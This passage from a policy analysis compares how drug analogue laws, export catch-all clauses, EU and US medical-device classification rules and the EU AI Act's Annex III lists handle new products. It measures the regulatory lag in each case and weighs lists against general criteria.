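| Advanced AI chips that TSMC made for Chinese customers | November 2024 | Rule on chip factories, January 2025 | about 10 weeks |

These gaps measure how much sooner officials could restrict a sale than publish a rule. They do not include the time before officials acted, which was long for the H20 and for many drugs.

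Officials can withdraw a letter as quickly as they can issue one in response to a new product, which makes the controls easy to trade away in negotiations. In late May 2025 the department told the main suppliers of chip-design software that they needed licences for China. Synopsys, one of the largest, stopped sales there and suspended its financial forecasts. The department lifted the requirement on 2 July, after a trade agreement.

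The department does not publish the letters, and there is no official count of them. The public mostly learns of one when a publicly traded company tells its investors or someone talks to the press. Letters to smaller firms may never become known. A competitor that has not received a letter may be free to make the same sale, unless another rule applies.

### Who bears the cost of doubt

| | Federal Analogue Act | Psychoactive Substances Act | Export catch-alls |
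|---|---|---|---|
| Covers a new item | From its first sale | From its first sale | Once officials notify the exporter or, under some rules, the exporter knows of a prohibited use |
| What officials have to show | Similar structure and effect, intent and knowledge, beyond reasonable doubt | Effect on the mind, no exemption, and that a supplier at least should have suspected the effect, beyond reasonable doubt | A risk of a prohibited use or user |
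| Who settles doubtful cases | A jury, separately in each case | Judges on the law, juries on the facts | Mainly licensing officials |
| How long this takes | Often years | Months to years | Days for a notice, weeks or months for a licence |

In criminal cases the prosecution must prove its case, so doubt should favour the seller. In practice doubt can harm both sides, because prosecutors may spend years on a case and lose, and a seller who guesses wrong may go to prison. The Zencense trial judge expressed concern that people selling an analogue may not know they are breaking the law until the jury decides.

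Exporters bear more of the cost because a notice stops the sale immediately. Officials do not have to prove that a buyer will misuse the item, and American law exempts most export-control decisions from ordinary court review. An exporter who disagrees can ask the department to reconsider or apply for a licence. American agencies are supposed to decide an application or refer it to the president within 90 days, but sales can take longer even with a licence, as they did for the H20 chip. Making exporters bear this risk is easier to defend when officials block a possible weapons component than it would be if they were imposing a prison sentence, because an exporter loses only money if they are wrong.

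Britain's ban is the most predictable of the three for new recreational drugs. A shopkeeper who sells a powder because it gets people high can be fairly sure the act covers it, which probably helps explain why so many shops stopped selling before the police took action. The American clause left sellers more reason to hope that a new drug was legal. According to Felman and colleagues, the Spice industry replaced JWH-018 before the DEA listed it, switching to AM-2201, and then moved to XLR-11 as a listing of AM-2201 approached. The Analogue Act had been in force for more than 20 years, but sellers still planned around the named listings.

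### How far catch-all clauses reduce lag

The Zencense case gives a rough measure of the time a catch-all clause can save. The Analogue Act let agents seize the company's XLR-11 in July 2012, almost ten months before the DEA's listing of the drug took effect in May 2013. DEA officials told GAO that a temporary order for one new fentanyl analogue typically took more than a year, so the time saved in other cases could be similar or longer.

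But the appeals court did not confirm that the act covered XLR-11 until December 2023, more than 11 years after the raid and a decade after XLR-11 was added to the list. Other issues, including fraud charges and the legality of the search, took up some of that time. The delay mattered less for public health than a delay in listing would have, because the authorities had already seized the drugs. It mattered more for the defendants and for anyone else who needed to know whether the substance was legal in 2012.

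Reported cases probably exaggerate how uncertain these clauses are. Defendants with little chance of winning often plead guilty, and appeals tend to involve disputed points of law, so easy cases rarely produce a detailed judgment. Sellers deterred by the clause leave no court record. Prosecutors bias the record in the other direction when they drop difficult cases or charge a listed drug instead, because those decisions hide the clause's weaknesses. The known export letters mostly involve large companies and may not reflect the experience of an ordinary machine-tool maker. A study that followed a random sample of investigations or notices from the start, including those that ended without a charge or a licence application, would give a better estimate.

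Despite these gaps, the records suggest that a catch-all clause shifts much of the lag to courts or licensing offices rather than ending it. The delay is shortest where one official can decide alone that the clause applies, as with export letters, and longest where each jury has to decide again. Governments have often added a specific entry later anyway, as they did for AET, XLR-11 and Nvidia's chips. With a specific entry, prosecutors don't have to argue that a drug is similar to a listed one, and every exporter has notice of the rule.

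## Medical device rules and the replacement of a list by criteria

The EU replaced its list for diagnostic tests with general criteria, whereas catch-all clauses leave a list in place. The criteria cover a new test from the day it goes on sale, but a long queue for outside review soon formed.

### The lists of 1998

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 98/79/EC* (1998) set common EU rules for in vitro diagnostic tests, which examine blood, urine or other samples outside the body. All tests had to meet its general safety and performance requirements. Whether anyone outside the company checked this depended mainly on two lists in Annex II:

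- List A covered tests for the main blood groups, HIV, hepatitis B, C and D, and HTLV, a virus that can cause leukaemia. A notified body had to assess the design in full and test manufactured products.
- List B covered a mixed group that included tests for rubella, chlamydia and the prostate cancer marker PSA, as well as home blood sugar meters. A notified body was involved, but those two steps were not mandatory.

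Other tests for home use got a limited check of the features that mattered to lay users. Manufacturers declared compliance themselves for all remaining tests, which made up 93 per cent of a sample registered in the Netherlands, according to *The impact of the new European IVD-classification rules* (van Drongelen, de Bruijn and colleagues, 2018), a study by the Dutch public health institute RIVM.

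Some of the lists' distinctions were odd. A chlamydia test needed outside review but a gonorrhoea test did not, and PSA was the only cancer marker on either list. A new test was in the self-declared group by default, however dangerous a wrong result might be.

### Adding the vCJD test

Variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (vCJD) is a fatal brain disease that people can catch by eating beef from cattle with "mad cow disease". British scientists identified it in March 1996. By early 2004 doctors had reported a patient who had probably caught it from a blood transfusion, so blood services had a strong reason to want a donor test.

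Such a test was on neither list, so a manufacturer could have sold one to blood banks on the basis of its own declaration. Britain was collecting about 2 million blood donations a year, so a test that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of uninfected donations would have produced about 20,000 false alarms a year, each about an incurable disease. A test that missed infections would have given blood services false confidence.

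The directive let member states request additions to Annex II, and Britain asked for vCJD tests to be added. FDAnews' *EC Proposes Adding vCJD Assays to IVD Directive Annex II List A* (2011) reported the resulting proposal in February 2011. The European Commission's *Commission Directive 2011/100/EU* (2011) added the tests to List A that December so that notified bodies would verify them. Member states had to apply the change from 1 July 2012.

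| Clock starts | Date | Time until the entry applied |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists identify the disease | March 1996 | 16 years 3 months |
| The EU adopts the directive | October 1998 | 13 years 8 months |
| Press reports the Commission's proposal | February 2011 | 1 year 4 months |
| The Commission adopts the entry | December 2011 | 6 months |

The 16-year figure overstates the failure, because for most of that time there was no practical blood test to list. A British research group published a promising prototype in February 2011, which detected the disease in 15 of 21 patients. The lag from that prototype to the entry was under a year and a half, and the entry may have come before any blood service could have bought a test.

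The case is better evidence of how rarely anyone used the procedure. The vCJD test was the only one the EU ever added to Annex II, although the directive stayed in force until May 2022. Meanwhile, companies brought out many new tests for infections, cancers and genetic conditions. Adding one entry required a government request, a proposal, a committee opinion and changes to national law, and few governments seem to have thought a single test worth the effort.

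### Seven rules and four classes

RIVM proposed classifying tests by rules in 2006, and an international group of regulators did the same in 2008. The EU adopted the idea in 2017, and the new law began to apply on 26 May 2022, according to the European Commission's *Regulation (EU) 2017/746* page. Replacing the list therefore took about as long as the longest measure of the vCJD lag.

The regulation sorts tests into classes A to D, with D the highest. Manufacturers of class A products can still declare compliance themselves, while classes B, C and D need a notified body. Seven rules determine the class:

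| Rule | What it covers | Class |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Screening blood, tissue or organs for infections before transfusion or transplant; detecting life-threatening infections with a high or suspected high risk of spreading; measuring the amount of infection where this is critical to managing a life-threatening disease | D |
| 2 | Matching blood or tissue for transfusion or transplant | C, or D for five major blood group systems |
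| 3 | Thirteen other purposes, including sexually transmitted infections, cancer and human genetic testing | C |
| 4 | Home tests | C, or B for some, such as pregnancy tests |
| 5 | General laboratory products, instruments and sample containers | A |
| 6 | Anything that no other rule covers | B |
| 7 | Control materials without an assigned value | B |

If more than one rule applies to a device, the device takes the highest class that results. Rule 3 now puts gonorrhoea and chlamydia tests in the same class, along with all tests for diagnosing cancer.

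Rule 6 reversed the default for tests that nobody had foreseen. They received no outside review under the directive, but under the regulation they get at least a class B review unless they fit the narrow description of class A.

Tests for West Nile virus, a mosquito-borne virus that can damage the brain, show how the two systems differ. Under the directive, the virus was on neither list, so the maker of a laboratory test could declare compliance itself. Under the regulation, the class depends on the test's intended purpose. A test for screening blood donations is in class D under Rule 1. A test for diagnosing sick patients from their blood or spinal fluid is in class C under Rule 3, provided the virus does not have a high risk of spreading. If the manufacturer states both purposes, the test is in class D.

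That proviso is open to dispute. People rarely infect each other with West Nile virus, which suggests a low risk. But van Drongelen and colleagues counted transmission by animals and insects when they interpreted the term, which could support class D for the diagnostic test too. The rules cover the new test immediately, but competent people could still disagree about its class.

Rule 1 also deals with uncertainty about new diseases, because a "suspected" high risk of spreading is enough. The Dutch sample included two tests for pandemic influenza that would now be in class D. Previously, manufacturers could declare these tests compliant themselves.

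COVID-19 arrived while the directive still applied, so manufacturers could sell laboratory tests and rapid tests for professional use without outside review. Germany's Paul Ehrlich Institute later checked 122 rapid tests on the European market and found that 26 detected fewer than three-quarters of the samples with a lot of virus. A notified body might have stopped some of these tests, but reviewing every test before sale would have delayed the good ones when hospitals urgently needed them.

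### From 7 to 84 per cent

The RIVM researchers estimated the effect of the new rules from a random sample of 1,000 of the 5,390 entries in the Dutch register. They dropped 54 entries that had too little information or were not for diagnostic tests, and classified the other 946 under the regulation. The share that needed a notified body rose from 7 to 84 per cent.

| Status under the directive | Entries | Class A | Class B | Class C | Class D |
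|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List A | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| List B | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Other home tests | 16 | 0 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Everything else | 881 | 150 | 479 | 247 | 5 |
| Total | 946 | 150 | 489 | 293 | 14 |

The old list had missed five of the 14 products in the highest class. One, a control material for HIV tests, was probably registered incorrectly, because List A covered such materials. The other four were the two influenza tests and two tests for screening donated blood or tissue. The gap is serious as a proportion, but there are too few products to estimate its size with any confidence.

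Most of the extra work has little to do with such tests. Class B accounts for 489 of the 796 entries that need a notified body, or 61 per cent. If the EU had required outside review only for classes C and D, 32 per cent of all entries would have needed a notified body. Class B reviews are considerably lighter, so the total workload grew less than the count suggests. Still, the decision to review class B at all added more reviews than the decision to use criteria did.

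The estimate has some weaknesses. Each register entry counts once, even if it covers several products, and however many units laboratories buy. The register includes only manufacturers based in the Netherlands, and nobody knew how complete it was. The researchers also had to interpret several vague terms themselves. They borrowed a definition of "life-threatening" from Canadian guidance and struggled to distinguish a "substance" from a "biological component". They put most glucose tests in class C because a wrong reading could lead to a dangerous treatment decision, but put a urine test that measured glucose among other things in class B. Different choices would have moved some tests between classes, though the researchers did not expect a large overall shift.

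### Too few reviewers

Notified bodies had to qualify again before they could review tests under the new regulation. According to EUbusiness, only seven had done so when the EU first extended the deadlines, and they were in four countries: Germany, France, the Netherlands and Slovakia. This was a particular problem for small manufacturers elsewhere, which tend to apply to a body in their own country or a neighbouring one. Without more time, many tests would have left the market because no notified body was available to review them.

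The EU adopted the first extension in 2022 and another in 2024. Farmatec's *Medical devices and in vitro diagnostic medical devices*, a Dutch government page, describes the first. The table shows the deadlines for tests that manufacturers had declared compliant themselves under the directive and that now need outside review.

| Class | Original deadline | After the 2022 extension | After the 2024 extension |
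|---|---|---|---|
| D | May 2022 | May 2025 | December 2027 |
| C | May 2022 | May 2026 | December 2028 |
| B | May 2022 | May 2027 | December 2029 |

The last of these tests may therefore not be fully reviewed until more than 12 years after the EU adopted the regulation. To get the extensions, manufacturers must meet conditions such as applying to a notified body by an earlier date, so they can't ignore the new law until the extensions end.

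Tests first sold after 26 May 2022 get no extra time and have had to comply in full from the start, according to the Dutch health inspectorate (IGJ, 2023). A laboratory can therefore choose between an old test that nobody outside the company has reviewed and a new rival that had to pass a review. An old test also loses its extra time if the manufacturer significantly changes its design or purpose, which gives companies a reason not to improve a mediocre product.

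The parallel regulation for other medical devices had similar trouble. *EU Commission proposes major reforms to MDR*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports the Commission's explanation that repeated extensions were meant to prevent shortages and let reviewers and manufacturers catch up. In September 2026, Gemmell still blamed backlogs on a shortage of notified bodies (*MDR and IVDR revision should mean much-needed simplification*). Gemmell advises device developers at InnoScot Health and so sees the delays from the applicants' side, but the Commission's account is similar.

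### Rule 11 and stated purpose

Medical software shows how much can depend on a single criterion. Under the EU's earlier device law, most standalone software was in class I, and manufacturers declared it compliant themselves. Rule 11 of the 2017 device regulation changed this:

- Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa. It moves to IIb if such a decision could cause serious harm or lead to surgery, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm.
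- Software that monitors bodily processes is in class IIa, or IIb if it monitors vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger.
- All other software is in class I.

The last line is the default, but it covers very little because most medical software is meant to inform decisions about diagnosis or treatment and so falls under the first rule. The law firm Gleiss Lutz concludes that virtually no medical software is in class I under the current rule. Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025) notes that even most apps that help patients manage their own condition have ended up in a higher class.

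The manufacturer's stated purpose also decides whether the regulation applies at all, so apps that use the same sensor and much of the same code can be regulated differently. An app that shows a runner's pulse for fitness training is not a medical device. An app offered for detecting an irregular heartbeat is a medical device in class IIa or higher, and one that warns hospital staff of dangerous changes in a patient's heart rhythm is in class IIb.

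This gives companies an incentive to describe their products modestly, as sellers of Spice did when they labelled it "not for human consumption". Makers of laboratory tests can similarly use the label "for research use only", which keeps a product outside the diagnostic regulation if the label is genuine. The law limits such relabelling because it defines a product's intended purpose by its advertising and sales statements as well as its label and instructions. A company that calls its app a wellness product in the small print but promises in advertisements that it detects heart disease has stated a medical purpose. Modest claims also reduce sales, because hospitals and insurers are unlikely to pay for a diagnostic tool that its maker won't call diagnostic.

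Companies can also dispute how serious the consequences of an error would be. A missed irregular heartbeat can lead to a stroke, so a strict reader of Rule 11 might put the detection app in class III, though a more lenient reader would point out that a doctor will normally examine the patient before deciding anything. In 2024 a Hamburg appeals court heard a dispute between competitors over a dermatology app that sent patients' photographs and answers to doctors. The manufacturer had put the app in class I, but the court thought it belonged in at least class IIa because doctors used the information for diagnosis.

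### The simplification proposal

The European Commission proposed changes to both regulations on 16 December 2025 in its *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro* (2025). An official evaluation had found that the existing rules caused unnecessary costs and administrative bottlenecks, as Amand-Eeckhout explains in *Medical devices* (2026), written for the European Parliament's research service.

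Several of the changes would reduce the work of notified bodies. Certificates would no longer be limited to five years, although the bodies would still carry out periodic reviews in proportion to the risk. Some reusable surgical instruments, accessories to implants and software would move to lower classes, and devices that reach the lowest class would often need no outside review. The European Medicines Agency would help national authorities coordinate disputed classifications, according to the European Parliament's summary.

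Lawyers disagree about how much the new version of Rule 11 would change. Crowell's *European Commission proposes simplifying the rules on EU medical and in vitro* identifies software as the most notable group that would move to a lower class. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* calls the changes modest and predicts that almost all medical software will remain in class IIa or above. It also notes that the proposal leaves the classification rules for diagnostic tests unchanged, so the jump that RIVM estimated would stand. Given this disagreement, manufacturers will probably have to wait for official guidance, as they did with the original rules.

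The proposal has moved more slowly than some expected. In March 2026, Simmons & Simmons' *EU proposes overhaul of MDR & IVDR* (2026) gave summer 2026 as the likely adoption date. By July, the Parliament's lead negotiator had published only a draft report, according to IDF's *Simplifying the EU medical devices framework* (2026). The Parliament's health committee adopted its position on 3 December, and Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reports that the full Parliament is due to vote later in the month. The Parliament must then agree on a text with the member states' governments.

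Reactions to the committee's vote matched each group's interests. Pharma Deutschland, an industry association, welcomed the improved classification rules in *MDR-Reform* and cited potential savings of €3.3 billion a year. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations, warned that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Its members include notified bodies that earn fees from those checks. Neither statement settles whether the devices that would move to a lower risk class are safe enough for self-declaration. That would require data on how often reviewers find serious faults in them.

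The slow progress also shows that criteria can be harder to change than a list. The Commission could add the vCJD test to the old list without a vote in Parliament. It can still reclassify a particular group of devices by itself, but rewriting a rule such as Rule 11 requires ordinary legislation, and a badly written rule affects thousands of products in the meantime.

### New devices in the United States

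American law places new types of medical device under the strictest controls by default. Congress created three device classes in 1976. A device of a type that was not on the market before 28 May of that year starts in class III, the highest, unless its maker can show that it is equivalent to a device already legally on sale. A class III device normally needs premarket approval, which requires its maker to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence of safety and effectiveness, usually from clinical trials.

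Class III rules would be excessive for a new kind of thermometer, so in 1997 Congress added a route called De Novo. A company can ask the FDA to put a new type of device in class I or II if general rules and special conditions are enough to control its risks. At first the company had to apply for equivalence and be refused before it could ask, but Congress removed that step in 2012.

IDx-DR, a system that examines photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes, took this route. It gave a result without a specialist looking at the picture, which no legally marketed device had done before. The company tested it on 900 people with diabetes, and in April 2018 the FDA put it in class II. The decision also created a category for later products, and in 2020 the FDA cleared a competitor, EyeArt, as equivalent to IDx-DR.

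The first company therefore pays to open a category that its rivals can use. In fiscal year 2025, the FDA's standard fee was about $24,000 for an equivalence application, $162,000 for De Novo and $541,000 for premarket approval. For most companies, the studies cost far more than the fees.

### Equivalence and drift

The equivalence route is called 510(k), after a section of the American device law. The new device must have the same intended use as an older one, known as its predicate. If its technology differs, the differences must not raise new kinds of safety questions, and the company must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. The FDA clears about 3,000 devices a year this way, often without a clinical trial.

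The predicate may itself have reached the market through a claim of equivalence, so a series of small changes can add up to a large one that nobody has assessed as a whole. If each device differs from its predicate by 5 per cent in some property, and reviewers reasonably consider this minor, the total difference after ten generations could be about 63 per cent (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63).

The best-documented case is the ASR XL, an artificial hip with a metal ball in a metal cup. The FDA cleared it in 2005 without requiring a clinical trial. Its maker, DePuy, recalled it worldwide in August 2010, after about 93,000 patients had received an ASR hip. British data showed that roughly one in eight needed another operation within five years. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced its ancestry in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (2013) and found a chain of 95 devices going back more than five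 decades. Some of the earliest were metal-on-metal hips that surgeons had stopped using because too many failed. They could still serve as predicates because the rules require a predicate to be legal but not to have worked well. In 2016 the FDA began to require premarket approval for metal-on-metal hips.

One bad chain does not show that the 510(k) route is unsafe in general. Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen found in 2011 that 71 per cent of the most serious device recalls over five years involved products cleared through 510(k), compared with 19 per cent for premarket approval. But the FDA clears far more devices than it approves, so the risk per device may well be lower for cleared ones. Cleared devices are also simpler on average, which makes a fair comparison difficult.

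The American default reverses the incentive that drug schedules create, because a device maker gains by arguing that its product is essentially the same as an older one. Placing a heavier burden on new devices reduces the number of untested products on sale, but it also encourages companies to describe real innovations as small variations, or to avoid changes that would end their product's equivalence to earlier devices.

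### Who bears the delay

| Regime | An unforeseen product starts with | Main way to a lighter burden |
|---|---|---|
| EU directive of 1998 | Self-declaration, except for home tests | Not needed |
| EU diagnostic regulation of 2017 | The class its purpose implies, or B if no other rule fits | State a narrower purpose, or argue for a lower class |
| US device law | Class III | Claim equivalence to an older device, or use De Novo |

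If the 2017 rules had applied in 2011, a vCJD test for blood donors would have been in class D from its first day, without a request from Britain or a new list entry. Criteria clearly do better than the old list on legal coverage.

The criteria also change how the remaining delay affects patients. Under the directive, an unlisted test could be on sale while officials decided whether it needed review, so patients risked being given a faulty test. Under the regulation, a new test must wait for review, and patients go without it in the meantime even if it is good. Which delay does more harm depends on how many new tests are faulty and how much better the rest are than what laboratories already use. The COVID-19 tests suggest that the share of faulty tests can be high when companies are in a hurry, but tests developed in an emergency are a poor guide to those developed in ordinary years.

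Nobody can yet measure whether the regulation has made diagnosis more accurate, because many older tests have not had to meet it in full. A useful study would compare the error rates of the same tests before and after review, and count the tests that manufacturers withdrew instead of applying for a certificate. The withdrawn tests will include inaccurate ones, but also good tests for rare diseases, with sales too small to cover the cost of one.

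## The legislative record of AI use lists so far

There is even less to measure for AI uses than for diagnostic tests. The duties attached to Annex III of the EU's AI Act start only in December 2027, so there is no enforcement record yet, and there is little evidence that providers are evading the list. The act's bans have applied since February 2025, but authorities could not enforce them until August 2026. But lawmakers have been writing and revising both lists since 2021, and the dates of their decisions give some measure of lag.

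### General-purpose models

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The draft sorted AI systems by intended use and had no rules for general-purpose models, which can write, translate, program and do much else. OpenAI had already released one, the large language model GPT-3, in mid-2020, but few people outside the industry paid attention until the company launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022.

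Some governments had noticed the gap earlier. The Council, where the member states' governments sit, adopted a position with provisions on general-purpose AI six days after ChatGPT's launch, so it must have drafted them before the launch. Parliament proposed stricter duties the following June. The Council and Parliament added the final act's separate chapter on these models to the Commission's draft, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline by the European Parliament's research service.

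The EU AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models applies regardless of how a model is used. Every provider of such a model has to write technical documentation and publish a summary of the model's training data. Providers of the most capable models must also test them for serious risks and report incidents. The act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. France, Germany and Italy resisted this approach late in the negotiations, arguing that the act should regulate applications of AI and not the technology itself.

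| Step | Date | Time since ChatGPT's launch |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament adopts its position | June 2023 | 6 months |
| Negotiators agree on the act | December 2023 | 12 months |
| The act enters into force | August 2024 | 20 months |
| Duties begin for new general-purpose models | August 2025 | 32 months |
| The Commission can fine their providers | August 2026 | 44 months |

The lag from GPT-3 to the first duties was a little over five years. The EU was lucky that ChatGPT appeared before the bill was final, because lawmakers could still add a chapter. After August 2024, they would have had to amend a finished act.

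### Adding a use to Annex III

Article 7 lets the Commission add a use to Annex III, or reword an existing one, without new legislation. The use must fall within one of the eight existing areas, and its risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must be at least as great as that of the uses already listed. The Commission has to consider, among other things, the system's intended purpose, how widely people are likely to use it, what data it processes and how much harm it has done or could do. To remove a use, the Commission must show that the use no longer poses a significant risk and that removing it would not reduce the overall level of protection.

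Parliament and the Council have three months to object to such a change, and either can extend this by another three. The power to make these changes lasts five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless one of them opposes the renewal.

The Commission must review the listed uses every year, but the areas only by 2 August 2028 and every four years after that. Adding an area or changing the bans takes ordinary legislation. Cabral points out in *Rethinking the List-Based Approach to High-Risk Systems Under the AI Act*, a 2025 law journal article, that even a narrow amendment to the EU's Cybersecurity Act took more than a year and a half. If the Commission proposed a new area straight after the 2028 review and lawmakers took as long, the area would become law in early 2030, though the Commission is free to propose one sooner.

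The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the first of the yearly reviews, came out in May and recommended no additions to Annex III. Seven member states had written that they saw no need for any, and governments generally thought it too early to judge. In a public consultation with 547 responses, about 20 per cent wanted uses or areas added or widened. The Commission counted everyone who skipped the question as satisfied with the list, so the other 80 per cent may include many people with no opinion.

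The Commission also reviewed 3,791 incidents from January 2024 to May 2025 in an OECD database and selected about 30 per cent for closer study. Roughly a third of those, or nearly 400, fell within the eight areas, and a "considerable number" of them did not clearly match any listed use. Many of these unmatched incidents were political disinformation campaigns, largely using deepfake videos and images. The database relies mostly on press reports from around the world, so it is a poor guide to how common each harm is in Europe, but the unmatched incidents suggest that the list already has gaps within the eight areas.

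Respondents to the consultation named several more. Annex III covers credit scoring, but it does not clearly cover software that screens tenants or decides who can have a phone contract. It covers pricing for life and health insurance but not for motor or home insurance. Debt collection is also missing. The Commission could add any of these under Article 7 if it found the risk high enough, but for now it plans to monitor them.

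Therapy chatbots are harder to classify. A chatbot offered as a treatment for depression is probably a medical device. If the company presents it as a wellbeing aid, device law may not apply, and the Commission found that most such chatbots do not match any use in Annex III either, unless they recognise emotions. The act's bans may cover the most manipulative ones. None of the eight areas clearly covers the rest, so listing them might require ordinary legislation. Presenting a chatbot as a wellbeing aid is not in itself evidence of evasion, because the description may be accurate for many of these products.

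The Commission is waiting mainly because nobody has experience enforcing the rules. This makes sense for judging whether the existing entries work. But a use that is not on the list produces no enforcement record, so evidence about it has to come from incidents, complaints and research.

### A risk test instead of a list

Cabral's main objection to Article 7 is that it applies only within the eight areas. An AI system in a new field could do obvious harm for years without falling under the high-risk rules, although other laws, such as data protection, might still apply.

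Cabral would have preferred a test in which the provider assesses a system's risk to people's rights before releasing it, and the result decides whether the system is high-risk. The test could perhaps adapt the impact assessment that the act already requires from some organisations that use high-risk AI. Systems for the uses in Annex III could still be presumed high-risk, and a provider could rebut that presumption only on limited grounds.

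The usual defence of the list is legal certainty. Cabral accepts this advantage in theory but thinks it lasts only until lawmakers change the list. A company may spend years developing an unlisted system and then face duties it could not have predicted, as developers of general-purpose models did. With a test instead of a list, it could work out at the start whether its system would probably count as high-risk. The provider of a borderline system would also have a reason to add safeguards, because lowering the risk could keep the system out of the high-risk class.

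An obvious problem is that providers would be assessing their own products. Cabral replies that the presumption would keep protection at its current level, that enforcement would deter abuse, and that providers understand their systems better than legislators do. But the presumption helps only with uses already on the list, and the test is meant to catch the others. A provider facing expensive duties has a financial reason to find that its new system is low-risk. Early predictions would also be reliable only if regulators later applied the test the same way, and disputes over how to classify medical software suggest they might not.

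Cabral proposes adopting the test the next time lawmakers have to reopen the act to add an area, rather than immediately, because an immediate change would disrupt companies preparing for the current rules.

### The exemption in Article 6(3)

The act already contains a risk test, but it can only take systems off the list. Under Article 6(3), a system that matches an entry in Annex III is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence a decision. It must be intended for at least one of these tasks:

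- a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories
- improving something a person has already finished, such as the wording of a letter
- detecting patterns in earlier decisions, such as marks that do not fit a teacher's usual grading, without replacing or influencing the teacher's judgement unless a person properly reviews the result
- preparing for an assessment, such as translating papers that an official will then read

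A system that profiles people can never qualify for the exemption. Software that files job applications by vacancy could be exempt, but software that ranks applicants by predicted performance could not. The Commission can add, change or delete the conditions for exemption through the same kind of act it uses to amend Annex III.

The provider decides whether its system qualifies for the exemption. It has to record its reasoning before the system goes on sale and register the system in an EU database. National authorities can ask to see the reasoning and reclassify the system. They can fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the high-risk duties, so the drafters must have expected some circumvention. But no official has to approve the exemption in advance, so a wrong claim can stand until somebody checks it.

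In November 2025 the Commission proposed abolishing the registration of exempt systems. Lawmakers kept it in the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the act in July 2026, and described it as "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". But they shortened the form, and providers no longer have to summarize why they consider a system not to be high-risk. The public will therefore see which condition a provider relies on but not the argument for it.

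Once the rules apply, the register could give an early sign of misuse, for example if most recruitment software were registered as exempt. It will still miss providers who describe their system's purpose so that it matches no entry on the list, because they have nothing to register.

### The amendments of July 2026

The amending law entered into force on 27 July, six days before the duties for Annex III systems were due to begin, and postponed them by 16 months, to December 2027. It also postponed by a year, to 2 August 2028, the duties for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Lawmakers said they did this mainly because the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance were late and many countries had not set up their authorities.

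The Commission had proposed that the duties start six months after it confirmed that standards and other support were ready, and no later than December 2027. Lawmakers instead chose fixed dates, which are easier to plan for but rule out an earlier start.

The April 2021 proposal included both credit scoring and the filtering of job applications. The duties for these uses will therefore begin six years and eight months after the Commission proposed listing them, slightly longer than the UN took to list JWH-018 after chemists identified it. The comparison makes the UN look a little better than it should, because the UN only had to add one item to an existing list, while the EU had to create a whole system of duties and authorities.

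Providers also have an incentive to release systems before the deadline, because the amending law makes clear that a single unit is enough to qualify for the exemption for systems already on sale. If a company lawfully sells one copy of a recruitment system in November 2027, it can keep selling the same version to private employers after that without meeting the new duties. Cabral expects many systems to change enough to lose the exemption, which seems likely for software that companies update often. Other providers may delay improvements to keep it, as makers of older diagnostic tests can.

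The amendments narrowed one entry in Annex III without changing the wording of any entry. The entry on critical infrastructure covers AI systems that are "safety components" of, for example, road traffic or the water supply, and lawmakers gave that term a narrower meaning. Software that only makes a water network's pumps more efficient is now normally excluded. Some respondents to the Commission's consultation had asked for a broader entry, covering any system on which reliable infrastructure depends.

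Lawmakers added bans on AI systems that produce intimate images without consent and on those that produce child sexual abuse material. Technology for making fake intimate images already existed when the Commission proposed the AI Act. An app called DeepNude, which generated fake nude pictures of women from ordinary photographs, had appeared nearly two years earlier, in June 2019.

The European Commission did identify this gap in its yearly review. It concluded that the existing bans on manipulative AI did not apply, because image generators do not manipulate their victims into harmful behaviour. But the Commission sent its report on 20 May 2026, a week after the Council had promised in writing to approve the text containing the new bans. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), the record of its final vote, gives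 the date of that promise.

The bans took effect just over a year after the Commission proposed the amending law in November 2025. Lawmakers added them to the bill during negotiations, as they had done with general-purpose models. These are only two cases, but in both the speed depended on a bill already being under negotiation when the problem became prominent. The amending law also supports Cabral's warning that reopening the act invites wider changes. The Commission proposed amending two regulations, but the final law amended three, partly to move AI in machinery out of most of the act and into the separate law on machines.

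### Guidelines and the status of each text

The act required the Commission to publish guidelines on high-risk classification, with practical examples, by 2 February 2026. The Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May, three and a half months late. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026), in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*, gave 23 June as the end of the public consultation, but a later newsletter, EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), gave 23 July. The newsletter also reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

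These guidelines matter because the Commission answered several requests to extend Annex III by promising to clarify the existing wording. It is still unclear whether a political deepfake tool counts as a system "intended to be used for influencing the outcome of an election". A general video generator is not intended for this, even if some customers use it that way, but a tool sold to campaigns for persuading voters probably is. The Commission also left some forms of personalised learning and some decisions about public benefits to the guidelines. A broad reading could extend an entry without an amendment, but guidelines cannot add a use that the entry's wording does not support.

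| Text | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Signed June 2024 | Final, in force since August 2024 |
| Amending law, Regulation 2026/1744 | Signed 8 July 2026 | Final, in force since 27 July 2026 |
| First yearly review of the lists | 20 May 2026 | Complete, but changes no rules |
| Guidelines on high-risk classification | 19 May 2026 | Draft, and not binding even once adopted |

### Colorado's list of decisions

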